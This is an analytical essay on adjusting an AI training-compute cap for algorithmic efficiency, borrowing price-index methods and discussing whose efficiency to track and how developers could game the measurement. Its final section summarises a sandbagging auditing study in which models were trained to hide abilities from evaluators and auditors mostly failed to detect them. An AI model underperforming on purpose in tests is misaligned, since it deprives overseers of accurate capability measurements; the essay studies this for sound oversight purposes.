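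Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, found that about 85% of personal computers left the market within a year, and that these tended to be the ones newer models had made obsolete. A matched-model index therefore left out many of the largest falls in value. It hardly moved between 1995 and 1999, while an index that adjusted for the computers' features fell by 15–19% a year.

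### Hedonic regression

Pakes made that adjustment with hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, applied it to the list prices of American four-door sedans. To compare two periods, the method fits an equation of this form:

log P = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + dD + u

P is the price of a car, and the x terms are its horsepower, weight and length. Each of the coefficients a₁ to a₃ is the proportional rise in price for one more unit of the corresponding feature, and a₀ is a constant. D, the time dummy, is 0 for cars sold in the first period and 1 for cars sold in the second. Its coefficient d is the change in price between the two periods for cars with the same features. u covers everything else that affects the price.

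Between 1950 and 1960, the average price of the sedans rose from $2,113 to $2,800, and their average horsepower rose from 115 to 211. Better quality explained the whole price rise at the 1950 values of the features, but only a little over half of it at the 1960 values. The time-dummy equation does not show this difference because it gives each feature the same value in both periods, so Griliches recommended it only for periods that are close together.

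A regression can give an unreliable estimate of a single feature's value and still produce a reliable index. In Pakes's regressions, the coefficients on processor speed changed sign from year to year, but the index stayed nearly the same whichever set of features the regression included.

### The price of light

The error in an index can grow much larger over a long period if the index tracks products instead of the service they provide. *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) describes economist William Nordhaus's history of lighting, in which he measured the light itself. A compact fluorescent lamp gives 30,000 times as much light as a cave dweller's fire for the same energy. By 1992 the price of light had fallen to one three-hundredth of its level in 1800.

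An index based on the price of energy would have left out the improvement in lamps. Relative to such an index, the price of light fell by 3.6% a year, or about a thousandfold over the 192 years. For a compute cap, training operations correspond to the energy and the model's performance to the light.

Nordhaus also tried to correct historical wages for similar errors in the prices of other goods. Official figures showed a 13-fold rise in real wages since 1800, but his corrected estimates were 40-fold and 190-fold. The higher estimate implies an average American income in 1800 of about $90 a year in 1991 dollars, which Bresnahan and Gordon find hard to believe. Nordhaus had measured the error for light but had to guess the errors for most other goods. A regulator would take a similar risk by applying a gain measured on one skill to untested skills.

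### Applying the methods to training

A strict matched-model index would be useless for a compute cap. Although the price of an unchanged laptop can fall, a given training recipe needs the same number of operations every year. All the progress comes from replacing one recipe with another, which the efficiency index would not count, so it would stay at 1 and the example cap would stay at 10^25 FLOP.

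The overlap method would also fail if the regulator copied it exactly, because it would treat any difference in compute between the old and new recipes as a difference in quality and never count the switch as progress. But a regulator can test models' quality directly instead of inferring it from the compute used to train them. In the overlap year, a developer can train one model with each recipe until both reach the same score, and the ratio of their compute is the gain. Tian and colleagues did nearly this when they compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. If their sevenfold gain also held at 10^25 FLOP, it would lower the example cap to 1.4×10^24 FLOP.

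Hedonic regression is an alternative when nobody will pay for such a pair of runs. The equation for training is

ln C = a + bq + Σ cⱼzⱼ + Σ dₜDₜ + u

C is a model's training compute, q is its performance and the z terms are its other characteristics. The coefficient b shows how much more compute each point of performance takes. Dₜ is 1 for models from year t and 0 for all others, and the base year has no dummy. The coefficient dₜ is then the change since the base year in the log of the compute needed for the same performance, and the efficiency index is

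A(t) = e^(−dₜ)

If d₃ is −3.3, A is 27 and the example cap in year three is 3.7×10^23 FLOP.

The regulator could measure q with the capability score that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, because they estimated it without using training compute. A score that included compute would make the regression circular.

Using a single value of b also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which the LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict. With enough models, the regulator could fit a separate equation for each year and compare how much compute each equation predicts is needed to reach base-year performance.

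Errors in the scores make the cap too loose. Random error in q pulls b towards zero, so the regression attributes too little of the growth in compute to better performance and underestimates the gain in efficiency. For example, if the true value of b is 0.154 (a 2.7-fold increase in compute for every 6.5 points) and the estimate is 10% too low, a 10-point rise in scores between the base year and year three makes A too low by a factor of 1.17.

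Improvements that the tests don't measure can also make a training efficiency index too low. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* cites an equivalent argument by Benkard and Bajari that unobserved characteristics can bias a hedonic price index upward.

### Which characteristics to hold constant

The regression holds constant every characteristic among the z terms, so the choice of these terms determines what counts as progress. Bresnahan and Gordon note a related problem with cars, where including weight can make the index misleading. Weight helps to predict a car's price, but buyers don't want it for its own sake.

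The number of parameters and the amount of training data would be even worse choices. Training compute is roughly proportional to their product (counting only active parameters), so a regression that included the logarithms of both would predict compute almost perfectly. The year would then explain nothing, and the index would stay at 1 however much methods improved.

Sparse activation, the technique behind mixture-of-experts models, needs more care. Suppose no models in the base year are sparse, all models in year three are, and sparsity cuts the compute needed to a third. If total efficiency has risen 27-fold, a regression that holds sparsity constant attributes only a ninefold gain to the year. A cap based on that figure would be 1.1×10^24 FLOP, three times too high.

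Including sparsity in the equation can still be useful if the regulator adds its effect back afterwards. Suppose only half the models in the year-three sample are sparse. Leaving sparsity out would give an average gain of 9 × √3, or 15.6, and a cap of 6.4×10^23 FLOP. If sparsity is included, the regulator can compare a dense base-year model with a sparse year-three model, which gives the full 27-fold gain and a cap of 3.7×10^23 FLOP.

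The same rule applies to architectures, optimisers and better data filtering. The regression can include them to show where a gain came from, but the index must not hold them constant.

| Characteristic | Hold constant in the index? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and output limit during testing | Yes | They change the score without any change in training |
| Help from a teacher model | Yes, unless its compute is in the count | It is an extra input |
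| Extra training to make a small model cheap to run | Yes | The extra operations pay for lower running costs |
| Sparse activation, architecture, optimiser, data filtering | No | They are ways of reaching the same result with less compute |
| Parameters and amount of data | No | Together they nearly determine compute |

The third row needs a precise definition. Developers who adopted the Chinchilla rule trained smaller models on more data because this was more efficient, so the index should count the saving. Some developers use even more data per parameter than is most efficient for training, because a smaller model costs less to run. The regression should therefore hold constant only how far a model's ratio of data to parameters exceeds the most efficient ratio, not the ratio itself.

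### Results the old method cannot reach

Griliches trusted the equation to price a new car only if the car had more or less of the same features as earlier cars, and no entirely new ones. Pakes checked for a similar problem by testing whether each old computer's features fell within the range on sale in the later year. Leaving out the computers that failed the check made little difference to that index. Such exclusions could matter much more in AI training, where a new method may reach scores that the old one never will.

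Suppose the old method's score on a test approaches but never reaches 80% as compute increases. It scores 60% with 10^25 FLOP, and the remaining gap of 20 points shrinks as C^(-0.2), where C is compute. The table shows the gain from a new method, depending on its score with the same 10^25 FLOP.

| New method's score | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10^25 | 1 |
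| 70% | 3.2×10^26 | 32 |
| 75% | 10^28 | 1,024 |
| 79% | 3.2×10^31 | 3.2 million |
| 80% or more | No amount is enough | No finite value |

The gain becomes meaningless well before it becomes infinite. An increase from 75% to 79% multiplies the gain by more than 3,000, although the two models may be about equally useful.

Economists have a comparable difficulty with new goods, which have no earlier price. In 1940 John Hicks proposed using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, now called its reservation price or virtual price. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated that the reservation price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal introduced in 1989, was about twice its actual price. If other new cereals were similar, the official price index for cereal was about 25% too high, or 20% after allowing for the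 maker's ability to raise the prices of its other brands.

The reservation price of a cereal is modest because shoppers can buy another cereal, but under some assumptions about demand a reservation price can be infinite. *Estimating the Benefits and Costs of New and Disappearing Products* uses sales of frozen juice to compare Hausman's approach with Robert Feenstra's. Feenstra's approach assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, so some demand remains at any price and the reservation price is infinite. The benefit to shoppers is still finite as long as other goods are reasonably good substitutes. By contrast, if an efficiency index uses the Törnqvist formula, one test with an infinite gain would make the whole index infinite and the cap zero, however small the test's weight.

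Measuring gains only at the base-year performance avoids infinite values, but it would miss a dangerous skill that a new method could give models if no base-year model had it. The IMF similarly notes that a fixed basket of goods from before the zip fastener was invented would correctly leave it out, but would no longer represent what people buy.

### A bound, a new base or a separate rule

Suppose a new method uses 2×10^24 FLOP to train a model that can plan and carry out long cyberattacks. No model trained with the old method can do this, including one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency as measured by the older tests has risen ninefold, so the recalibrated cap is 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

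The regulator could start with a lower bound on the gain. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, suggests one for new goods, found by extending the demand curve in a straight line from the current price. If a 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%, the line reaches zero sales at 1.5 times the current price, and the true reservation price is normally higher. In the cyberattack example, the new method's gain is at least 10^26 divided by 2×10^24, or 50, so the new run's effective compute is at least ten times the original limit of 10^25 FLOP.

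That bound shows that the run was too large, but not how low the cap should be. To find out, developers could train smaller models with the new method. If a well-tuned run of 5×10^23 FLOP does not produce the skill, the threshold lies between that and 2×10^24. The cap from the older tests is also in this range, so it may be too high. A cautious regulator would set the cap at 5×10^23 FLOP until further runs narrowed the range.

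The regulator could then make this the first cap in a new base year. If the new method's efficiency tripled every year, the cap would fall to 5.6×10^22 FLOP after two years. The regulator would no longer need to compare the new method with the old one, but setting the starting level is a new decision about risk, and governments could use it to loosen the cap. An error in the new index may also matter more. If doubling compute under the new method adds as much capability as a hundredfold increase did under the old one, a cap set at twice the right level would do far more damage than before.

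A separate rule would keep the existing index for familiar methods and require approval, or a different cap, for models trained in other ways. It could take effect before anyone had measured the new method's efficiency. But the rule would have to define what counts as a new method, which is difficult when developers combine old and new techniques in one model. A definition based on results may be easier to apply, such as one that covers any model scoring above the range familiar methods are known to reach.

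These options work best in sequence. The regulator can use a separate rule to hold back large runs while it gathers enough results for a bound. Moving to a new base makes sense once there are results from models of several sizes to show how the method scales. Waiting has a downside, as in Hausman's example of mobile phones, which the US consumer price index left out for 15 years after they went on sale.

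### Reasoning models and other training objectives

On a broad benchmark measure, older training methods seem able to match models trained to reason at length, given enough compute. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues' benchmark study, GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and o1 scored 2.28 at its high setting. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, therefore scored more than halfway from GPT-4o to o1. If scores rose with compute at the average rate for the Llama families, matching o1 would take about three times GPT-4.5's effective compute, and matching o3, which scored 2.51, would take about 12 times.

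Under the same assumptions, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is equivalent to a 21-fold increase in compute. If the extra training took 10% more compute, the gain was about 19-fold, which would lower the example cap to 5.3×10^23 FLOP. The gain would be smaller if both models had the same output limit.

The broad score can't prove that an old equivalent exists, because a single number gives a finite distance even if the old method could never learn one of the skills. The regulator would have to check whether conventional models keep improving on each test as they get larger. If their scores on some tests level off below those of reasoning models, as in the table above, those tests need one of the special treatments. Otherwise, reasoning training can enter the index like any other method.

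New training objectives can make loss unusable as the measure of performance. A text diffusion model, for example, learns to restore missing words throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one, and researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on its loss. Suppose the true loss is 2.0 and the bound is 2.05. If the scaling law has a loss floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.1, using the bound would understate the model's effective compute by a factor of 4.7, and the cap would be too high as a result.

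A model trained only to predict video or the results of a robot's actions may have no text loss. The regulator can still compare it with older models on tasks that both can attempt, such as controlling the same robot. If the older models can't attempt the task, regression can't provide a comparison, and the regulator needs a separate rule until it has enough results to set a new base.

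## Whose efficiency the index should track

The formula for the efficiency index assumes that every developer has the same methods in year t, but developers keep their best methods secret, and some are well ahead of others. A regulator therefore has to decide whose methods the index follows, a question price statisticians have argued over since the 1950s.

### Rich and poor households

In 1959 the economist Sigbert Prais asked whose cost of living a price index measures. Households buy different things, so their inflation rates differ. Suppose a rich household spends €9,000 a month and its prices rise by 2%, while a poor one spends €1,000 and its prices rise by 10%. Average inflation is 2.8% if we weight the households by spending and 6% if we weight them equally. Economists call the spending-weighted index plutocratic and the equally weighted one democratic.

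The US consumer price index is plutocratic, meaning that it reflects the purchases of the rich more than those of the poor, as the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) explains. A democratic index, which weights all households equally, would need data that are much harder to collect. In *Price Index Aggregation* (2005), Frank Fisher argued that the choice between the two depends on value judgements about the distribution of income, and that neither is satisfactory except in very special circumstances.

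An index can weight AI developers in the same two ways, by compute or equally. Suppose one developer does 90% of all training and has become 27 times more efficient in three years, while nine smaller developers share the other 10% and have each become eight times more efficient. A Törnqvist index weighted by compute gives a 24-fold efficiency gain and an example cap of 4.2×10^23 FLOP. With equal weights, the gain is ninefold and the cap is 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

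Both figures are averages, which don't suit a safety cap very well. A model trained above the intended level is just as dangerous if nine other developers stay below it. A regulator who wants nobody to exceed that level needs to know what the most efficient developer can do. The purpose of the cap therefore partly settles the value judgement that Fisher found missing from price theory, though the regulator still has to decide how much inconvenience to impose on other developers.

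### Four candidates

The index could follow the best methods known to anyone, the practice of the best laboratory, typical practice, or each developer's own efficiency. The table assumes that efficiency doubles each year for an ordinary developer, triples for the best laboratory, and quadruples for someone who could combine every method known anywhere. The last two columns show the base-year compute needed to match a run at the cap.

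| What the index follows | Gain after three years | Example cap (FLOP) | Best laboratory at the cap | Ordinary developer at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods known to anyone | 64 | 1.6×10^23 | 4.2×10^24 | 1.25×10^24 |
| Best laboratory | 27 | 3.7×10^23 | 10^25 | 3×10^24 |
| Typical practice | 8 | 1.25×10^24 | 3.4×10^25 | 10^25 |
| Each developer's own efficiency | 27 or 8 | 3.7×10^23 or 1.25×10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

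Tracking the best methods known to anyone is the safest choice, because a developer could start using any of them at any time. It is also the most literal reading of c(q₀, t), the least compute that could reach the original capability. But one laboratory may have better data cleaning and another a better optimiser, so neither can match what they could build together. A cap based on the combined methods holds even the best laboratory to less than half the intended level. To calculate it, the regulator would have to learn every developer's secret methods and guess how well those methods would combine.

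An index of the best laboratory's practice uses methods that someone has made work together. It holds the leader to the original limit and everyone else below it, which is hard on ordinary developers. If one of them trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, the run would be equivalent to a base-year run of 8×10^24 FLOP. The original cap allowed a base-year run of that size, but the developer's run would be illegal under the index.

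Typical practice is much easier to measure than the leader's. Researchers can estimate it from published recipes and public models, and one unusual model hardly moves an average. Most developers would also find the cap fair. But under a cap that tracks typical practice, the leader can train a model equivalent to 3.4×10^25 FLOP, and its advantage keeps growing. After ten years at these rates, the leader could reach 58 times the intended level.

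If the regulator used a separate efficiency figure for each developer, every cap would be right on the day it was set, but methods spread between developers. If an ordinary developer with a cap of 1.25×10^24 FLOP hired a few of the leader's engineers and adopted its methods, it too could build the equivalent of 3.4×10^25 FLOP until the regulator updated its cap. A developer also has no single efficiency to measure, since Mertens and colleagues found wide differences among models from the same company. Individual caps would also give developers a reason to appear less efficient than they are.

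### How far practices differ

The threefold and twofold rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured the efficiency gap between the best laboratory and typical practice at the scale of the example cap, but several findings are relevant.

In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains along two frontiers. The sixfold annual gain is for the models that were most capable at release. For the models with the best methods of their time, meaning the highest b regardless of the size of the training run, the gain was about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. After three years, the example cap would be 4.6×10^22 FLOP at the sixfold rate and 1.4×10^22 FLOP at the ninefold rate.

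The two frontiers differ because a developer can build the most capable model with ordinary methods and a lot of compute. A binding cap prevents this, so the ninefold figure is closer to what a regulator needs. It is probably also more fragile. Picking the highest b at each date tends to select models with underestimated compute or lucky scores. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, but a model distilled from an undisclosed teacher would look like one with excellent methods. With the slope from LLaMA 2, both frontiers give a fourfold figure.

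The leading companies seem fairly close together. The ten most capable models in the study, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress at the usual pace. At the average Llama slope, this gap equals a factor of 3.3 in effective compute, and some of it must come from larger training runs.

The choice of basket can affect which laboratory counts as best. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI in which two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability. The other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is a profile common in Claude models that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Anthropic would tend to lead on a basket heavy in coding but not on one heavy in images.

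Some of the gap between large and small developers comes from scale rather than secrets. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has most benefited developers with more compute, because the largest gains grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A small developer and a large one could therefore use the same design and report very different gains. If the regulator averaged the two gains, the example cap would be 4.8×10^24 FLOP. But either developer would get the full fourfold gain when training near the cap, so the cap should be 2.5×10^24 FLOP. An index of typical practice should therefore cover only developers who train near the scale of the cap.

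### When the leader changes

The leading laboratory changes over time. After the speed-up that nostalgebraist dates to 2024, OpenAI overtook its rivals, and for a while its trend was practically the frontier's trend. Anthropic sped up about a year later, then caught up and took OpenAI's place. Because each company sped up only once, the frontier never reached four times its original pace.

These are trends in capability, which also rises with compute, so they don't measure either company's efficiency. But they do show how a chained index could go wrong. Suppose laboratory O's efficiency rises from 1 to 4 in the first year and to 6 in the second, while laboratory N's rises from 1 to 2 and then to 8.

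| | Laboratory O | Laboratory N | Best level | Fastest growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Year one | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold (O) |
| Year two | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4-fold (N) |

If the regulator multiplies together the fastest growth factor from each year, the index is 16 and the example cap is 6.3×10^23 FLOP, when they should be 8 and 1.25×10^24 FLOP. Half of N's growth in year two was catching up with O, so this method counts the same progress twice. To avoid this, the regulator should compare the best level in each year with the base year.

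### What METR saw at Anthropic

A regulator needs access to the inside of the best laboratory to track its efficiency. The most thorough attempt by outsiders so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, interviewed employees about fifteen times and accepted no payment.

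METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On AECI, Anthropic's capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

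The difference matters a lot for a cap. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Better methods would then have to account for all of it. Suppose that efficiency used to triple and training compute to quadruple each year, so that effective compute grew 12-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 144-fold. If training compute still only quadrupled, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold, and the example cap would fall to 2.8×10^23 FLOP after one year. At 1.4 times the old pace, efficiency would grow about eightfold and the cap would be 1.2×10^24. A regulator who relied on the old threefold rate would set it at 3.3×10^24.

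Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra estimates that if software alone doubles overall progress, efficiency must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, compared with 3.3 times in the illustration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The gap between leading laboratories and everyone else could widen if METR is right in its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up from internal models at about 12-fold, according to Cotra, and ordinary developers can't use those models until Anthropic releases them.

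### Confidential evidence

Anthropic gave METR much of what a regulator would need for an efficiency index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, and benchmark scores for internal models. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

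Publishing the evidence for an index could help ordinary developers catch up with the leader, which would raise the typical efficiency the regulator was trying to measure. But a developer whose cap fell by a factor of ten would want to see that evidence, and so would a government with a veto over the change.

Secrecy also lets a company choose how to word its results. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate for both 1.97 and 1.2, but calculating an index requires the specific figure. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk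 Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Companies do sometimes disclose such data despite the competitive risk. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors where the company stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Within two weeks, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. Neither company published the compute behind its curve.

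Statistical offices can publish price indices while keeping each shop's answers confidential because the average includes thousands of shops. If an index follows only the leading laboratory, anyone can divide the original cap by the new one and learn how efficient that laboratory is. Setting a separate cap for each developer would reveal every developer's figure, though rivals would still not learn the methods behind it. The regulator could disclose less by moving the cap only in factors of two, but the cap could then be wrong by up to a factor of two.

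### Methods that no released model uses

An index based on released models is always somewhat out of date. A developer settles most of its methods before a large run starts, and may test the finished model for months before releasing it. If release comes nine months after the methods are settled and efficiency triples each year, released models understate current efficiency by a factor of 2.3. In year three the example cap would be 8.4×10^23 FLOP instead of 3.7×10^23.

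Anthropic's internal models show that the delay can affect measured progress. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the released models could argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The internal models rule this out. Adding the latest internal model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's internal model is about 7 AECI points ahead of the best publicly released one. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase, the gap corresponds to a 2.9-fold increase in effective compute, though part of it may come from a larger run.

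Unused methods can also accumulate for much longer. If gw is right that OpenAI's jump in early 2026 applied two years of research at once, those methods would have multiplied training efficiency by nine, assuming it triples each year. Under a cap still set at 10^25 FLOP, the company's next run could have used the equivalent of 9×10^25 FLOP.

A cap could itself add to the stock of unused improvements if developers keep refining their methods while few large runs are legal. Larsen and colleagues observe that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves something in reserve that could later speed it up. If a company moves chips from research to serving customers, for instance, it can later move them back. They think such a reserve does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that burst may never come if the limits last or governments lift them gradually.

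If the index counted unused methods, the cap would already have fallen by the time a developer applied them, so the burst would be much smaller. But a method that has worked only in small experiments may help less in a full run, and then the cap would be too strict. The regulator could count a method once its developer has tested it at, say, a hundredth of the cap, and correct its estimate of the gain after the first large run.

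The necessary measurements may already exist. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results. A regulator could instead have an auditor collect them in confidence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for compute, in which companies would regularly disclose how much goes to customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The same auditor could look at efficiency experiments, which reveal far more about a company's methods than its compute budget does.

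### A frontier cap with exceptions

An index that tracks the most efficient laboratory, including methods it has tested but not yet released, seems the best default for a safety cap. If an index based on typical practice sets the limit too loosely, the developer most able to build something dangerous gets the extra effective compute. Tracking the leader may restrict ordinary developers more than necessary, but the regulator can relax some of those restrictions.

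It could do so with exceptions. In the illustration, every developer would start with a cap of 3.7×10^23 FLOP. A developer that wanted more would show an auditor its complete recipe before the run, and could receive up to 1.25×10^24 FLOP if its methods were only eight times as efficient as those of the base year. The approval would cover only that recipe, so a developer that later adopted better methods would have to apply again.

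Such exceptions would need short terms. An eightfold gain puts an ordinary developer only about 13 months behind a leader whose efficiency triples every year, and a single published paper or theft could close much of that gap in a week.

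## How developers could distort the index

An index that follows the most efficient laboratory relies on evidence from that laboratory, which has a stake in the result. AI companies normally want high test scores, which attract customers and investors, but a recalibrated cap gives them a reason to want low ones.

### Why a developer would want to look inefficient

A higher measured efficiency lowers the cap for everyone. Suppose the best laboratory has become 27 times more efficient in three years but persuades the regulator that it is only 9 times more efficient. The example cap is then 1.1×10^24 FLOP instead of 3.7×10^23. The laboratory can train a model that would have taken 3×10^25 FLOP in the base year, three times the original limit.

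Other ways of slowing AI create a similar incentive. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for serving customers and for openly published safety work. The government would adjust those minimums according to measured capabilities, so a company would probably gain by scoring low.

In the base year, developers have the opposite incentive, because a higher score that year raises the cap in every later year. At 6.5 ECI points per 2.7-fold increase in compute, inflating base-year scores by 3 points would make later caps about 1.6 times as high as they should be.

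How much one developer can move the index depends on how the index combines developers' gains. If ten developers have equal weight in a Törnqvist index, a developer that understates its gain threefold raises the cap by 12%. If that developer has 90% of the weight, it raises the cap 2.7-fold. If the index instead follows the leader, and the second-best developer honestly reports a 20-fold gain, the leader can't push the index below 20 or the cap above 5×10^23 FLOP. But the second-best developer also benefits from a looser cap, so it has little reason to correct the leader's figure and may understate its own.

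A developer could lower measured effective compute by withholding a single model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, 4 points above GPT-5. If the company had withheld it and GPT-5 had remained the best model, the effective compute inferred from the top score would have been lower by a factor of 1.8. Smaller distortions would be hard to notice because they could fall within a score's uncertainty interval. Gemini 3 Pro's interval extends 2.4 points below the estimate, and a shortfall of that size would loosen a cap by about 45%.

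A shortfall like this would reduce measured efficiency by the full amount. A regulator with the right compute figure but too low a score would mistake the missing capability for a lack of algorithmic progress.

### Commercial pressure in the other direction

A company that hid its model's coding ability from a regulator would still want to show it to customers, so the regulator can count the highest credible score from any source, including the company's own advertising. The company could then lower the index only by advertising a weaker product.

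Commercial incentives discourage developers from understating a model's abilities only when those abilities help sell it. Customers don't choose a model for its loss on held-out text, and a company has no commercial reason to prove that its model can handle tasks involving pathogens. An index based on loss, or on a basket of tasks weighted by danger, is therefore more vulnerable to understatement than an index of everyday coding and writing. Internal models are also vulnerable because the company isn't selling them yet.

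Competition can also discourage disclosure, though peer pressure may counteract this. After OpenAI published its loss figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish theirs, or in Anthropic's case to explain why loss was a poor metric. Anthropic did both four days later. Neither company was under a legal cap that depended on these figures, so their openness in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would behave under one.

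### Four kinds of distortion

A developer can optimise for the tested tasks, for example by training on questions much like those in the test. The model's score then overstates its general ability. This can also happen by accident, when test questions circulate on the web and end up in training data.

A developer can also lower its score by neglecting the tasks in the test and putting its effort into other skills. The score is then accurate for the tested tasks but understates what the developer's methods can achieve. Unlike an ordinary change in the mix of training inputs, this neglect is a response to the test.

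Underperformance means the model has the ability but doesn't show it in the test. Selective disclosure means the developer chooses which results the regulator sees, which requires no change to the model.

| Behaviour | Effect if it happens in the base year | Effect if it happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising for the tested tasks | Later caps too loose | Cap too strict |
| Neglecting the tested tasks | Later caps too strict | Cap too loose |
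| Underperforming when tested | Later caps too strict | Cap too loose |
| Disclosing only strong results | Later caps too loose | Cap too strict |
| Disclosing only weak results | Later caps too strict | Cap too loose |

In year three, an error of 5 ECI points would move the example cap from 3.7×10^23 FLOP to either 1.7×10^23 or 8.0×10^23, depending on the error's direction. An error that affects the base year and the current year equally cancels out. The regulator should therefore worry most about changes in developers' behaviour, and introducing a cap is likely to cause one.

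### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is already common. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, takes its problems from public software projects that many developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen.

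Training a model on benchmark data can substantially raise its scores on those benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on about 13,700 examples that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. On one mathematics benchmark, it scored 44.5%, against 37.5% for a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

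If the six benchmarks had a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale, the difference of 10.8 percentage points would correspond to about 4 ECI points, or a doubling of effective compute. Contamination that large in year three would halve the example cap to 1.9×10^23 FLOP, even though no method had improved.

Loss can be even more sensitive to test problems in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They fitted scaling laws to the models' loss on the same problems. The estimated loss floor for models trained with no copies was 3.59, and nearly every model trained with a single copy had a loss below that floor.

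On the fitted curve, no amount of compute would let a clean model match a model trained on one copy of the problems. An index based on that text would therefore have no finite value for the gain. Yet the contaminated models were hardly better at mathematics. With up to ten copies, they solved about as few problems as clean models, and their scores jumped only at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models did no better than clean ones.

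These models were tiny, and one copy of MATH made up between 0.02% and 0.2% of their training data. It would be a far smaller share of the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text dilutes the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models can forget contaminated questions as training continues. For questions repeated 144 times, though, the effect was still detectable after further training on five times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Heavy repetition, or contamination near the end of training, is therefore more serious than a few stray copies early in a long run, which may matter little.

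### Models that underperform

The best evidence on deliberate underperformance comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which reports an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their abilities in tests. A second team of three or four people tried to identify which models were hiding abilities. After 160 person-hours, it had judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

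The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models themselves. They found the model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

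This result is more useful for an efficiency index than for a regulator who wants to punish cheating. The index has to measure only the model's full ability, and the extra training recovered that whether or not the auditors could tell who had cheated. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities hidden in this way may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for reasons of its own.

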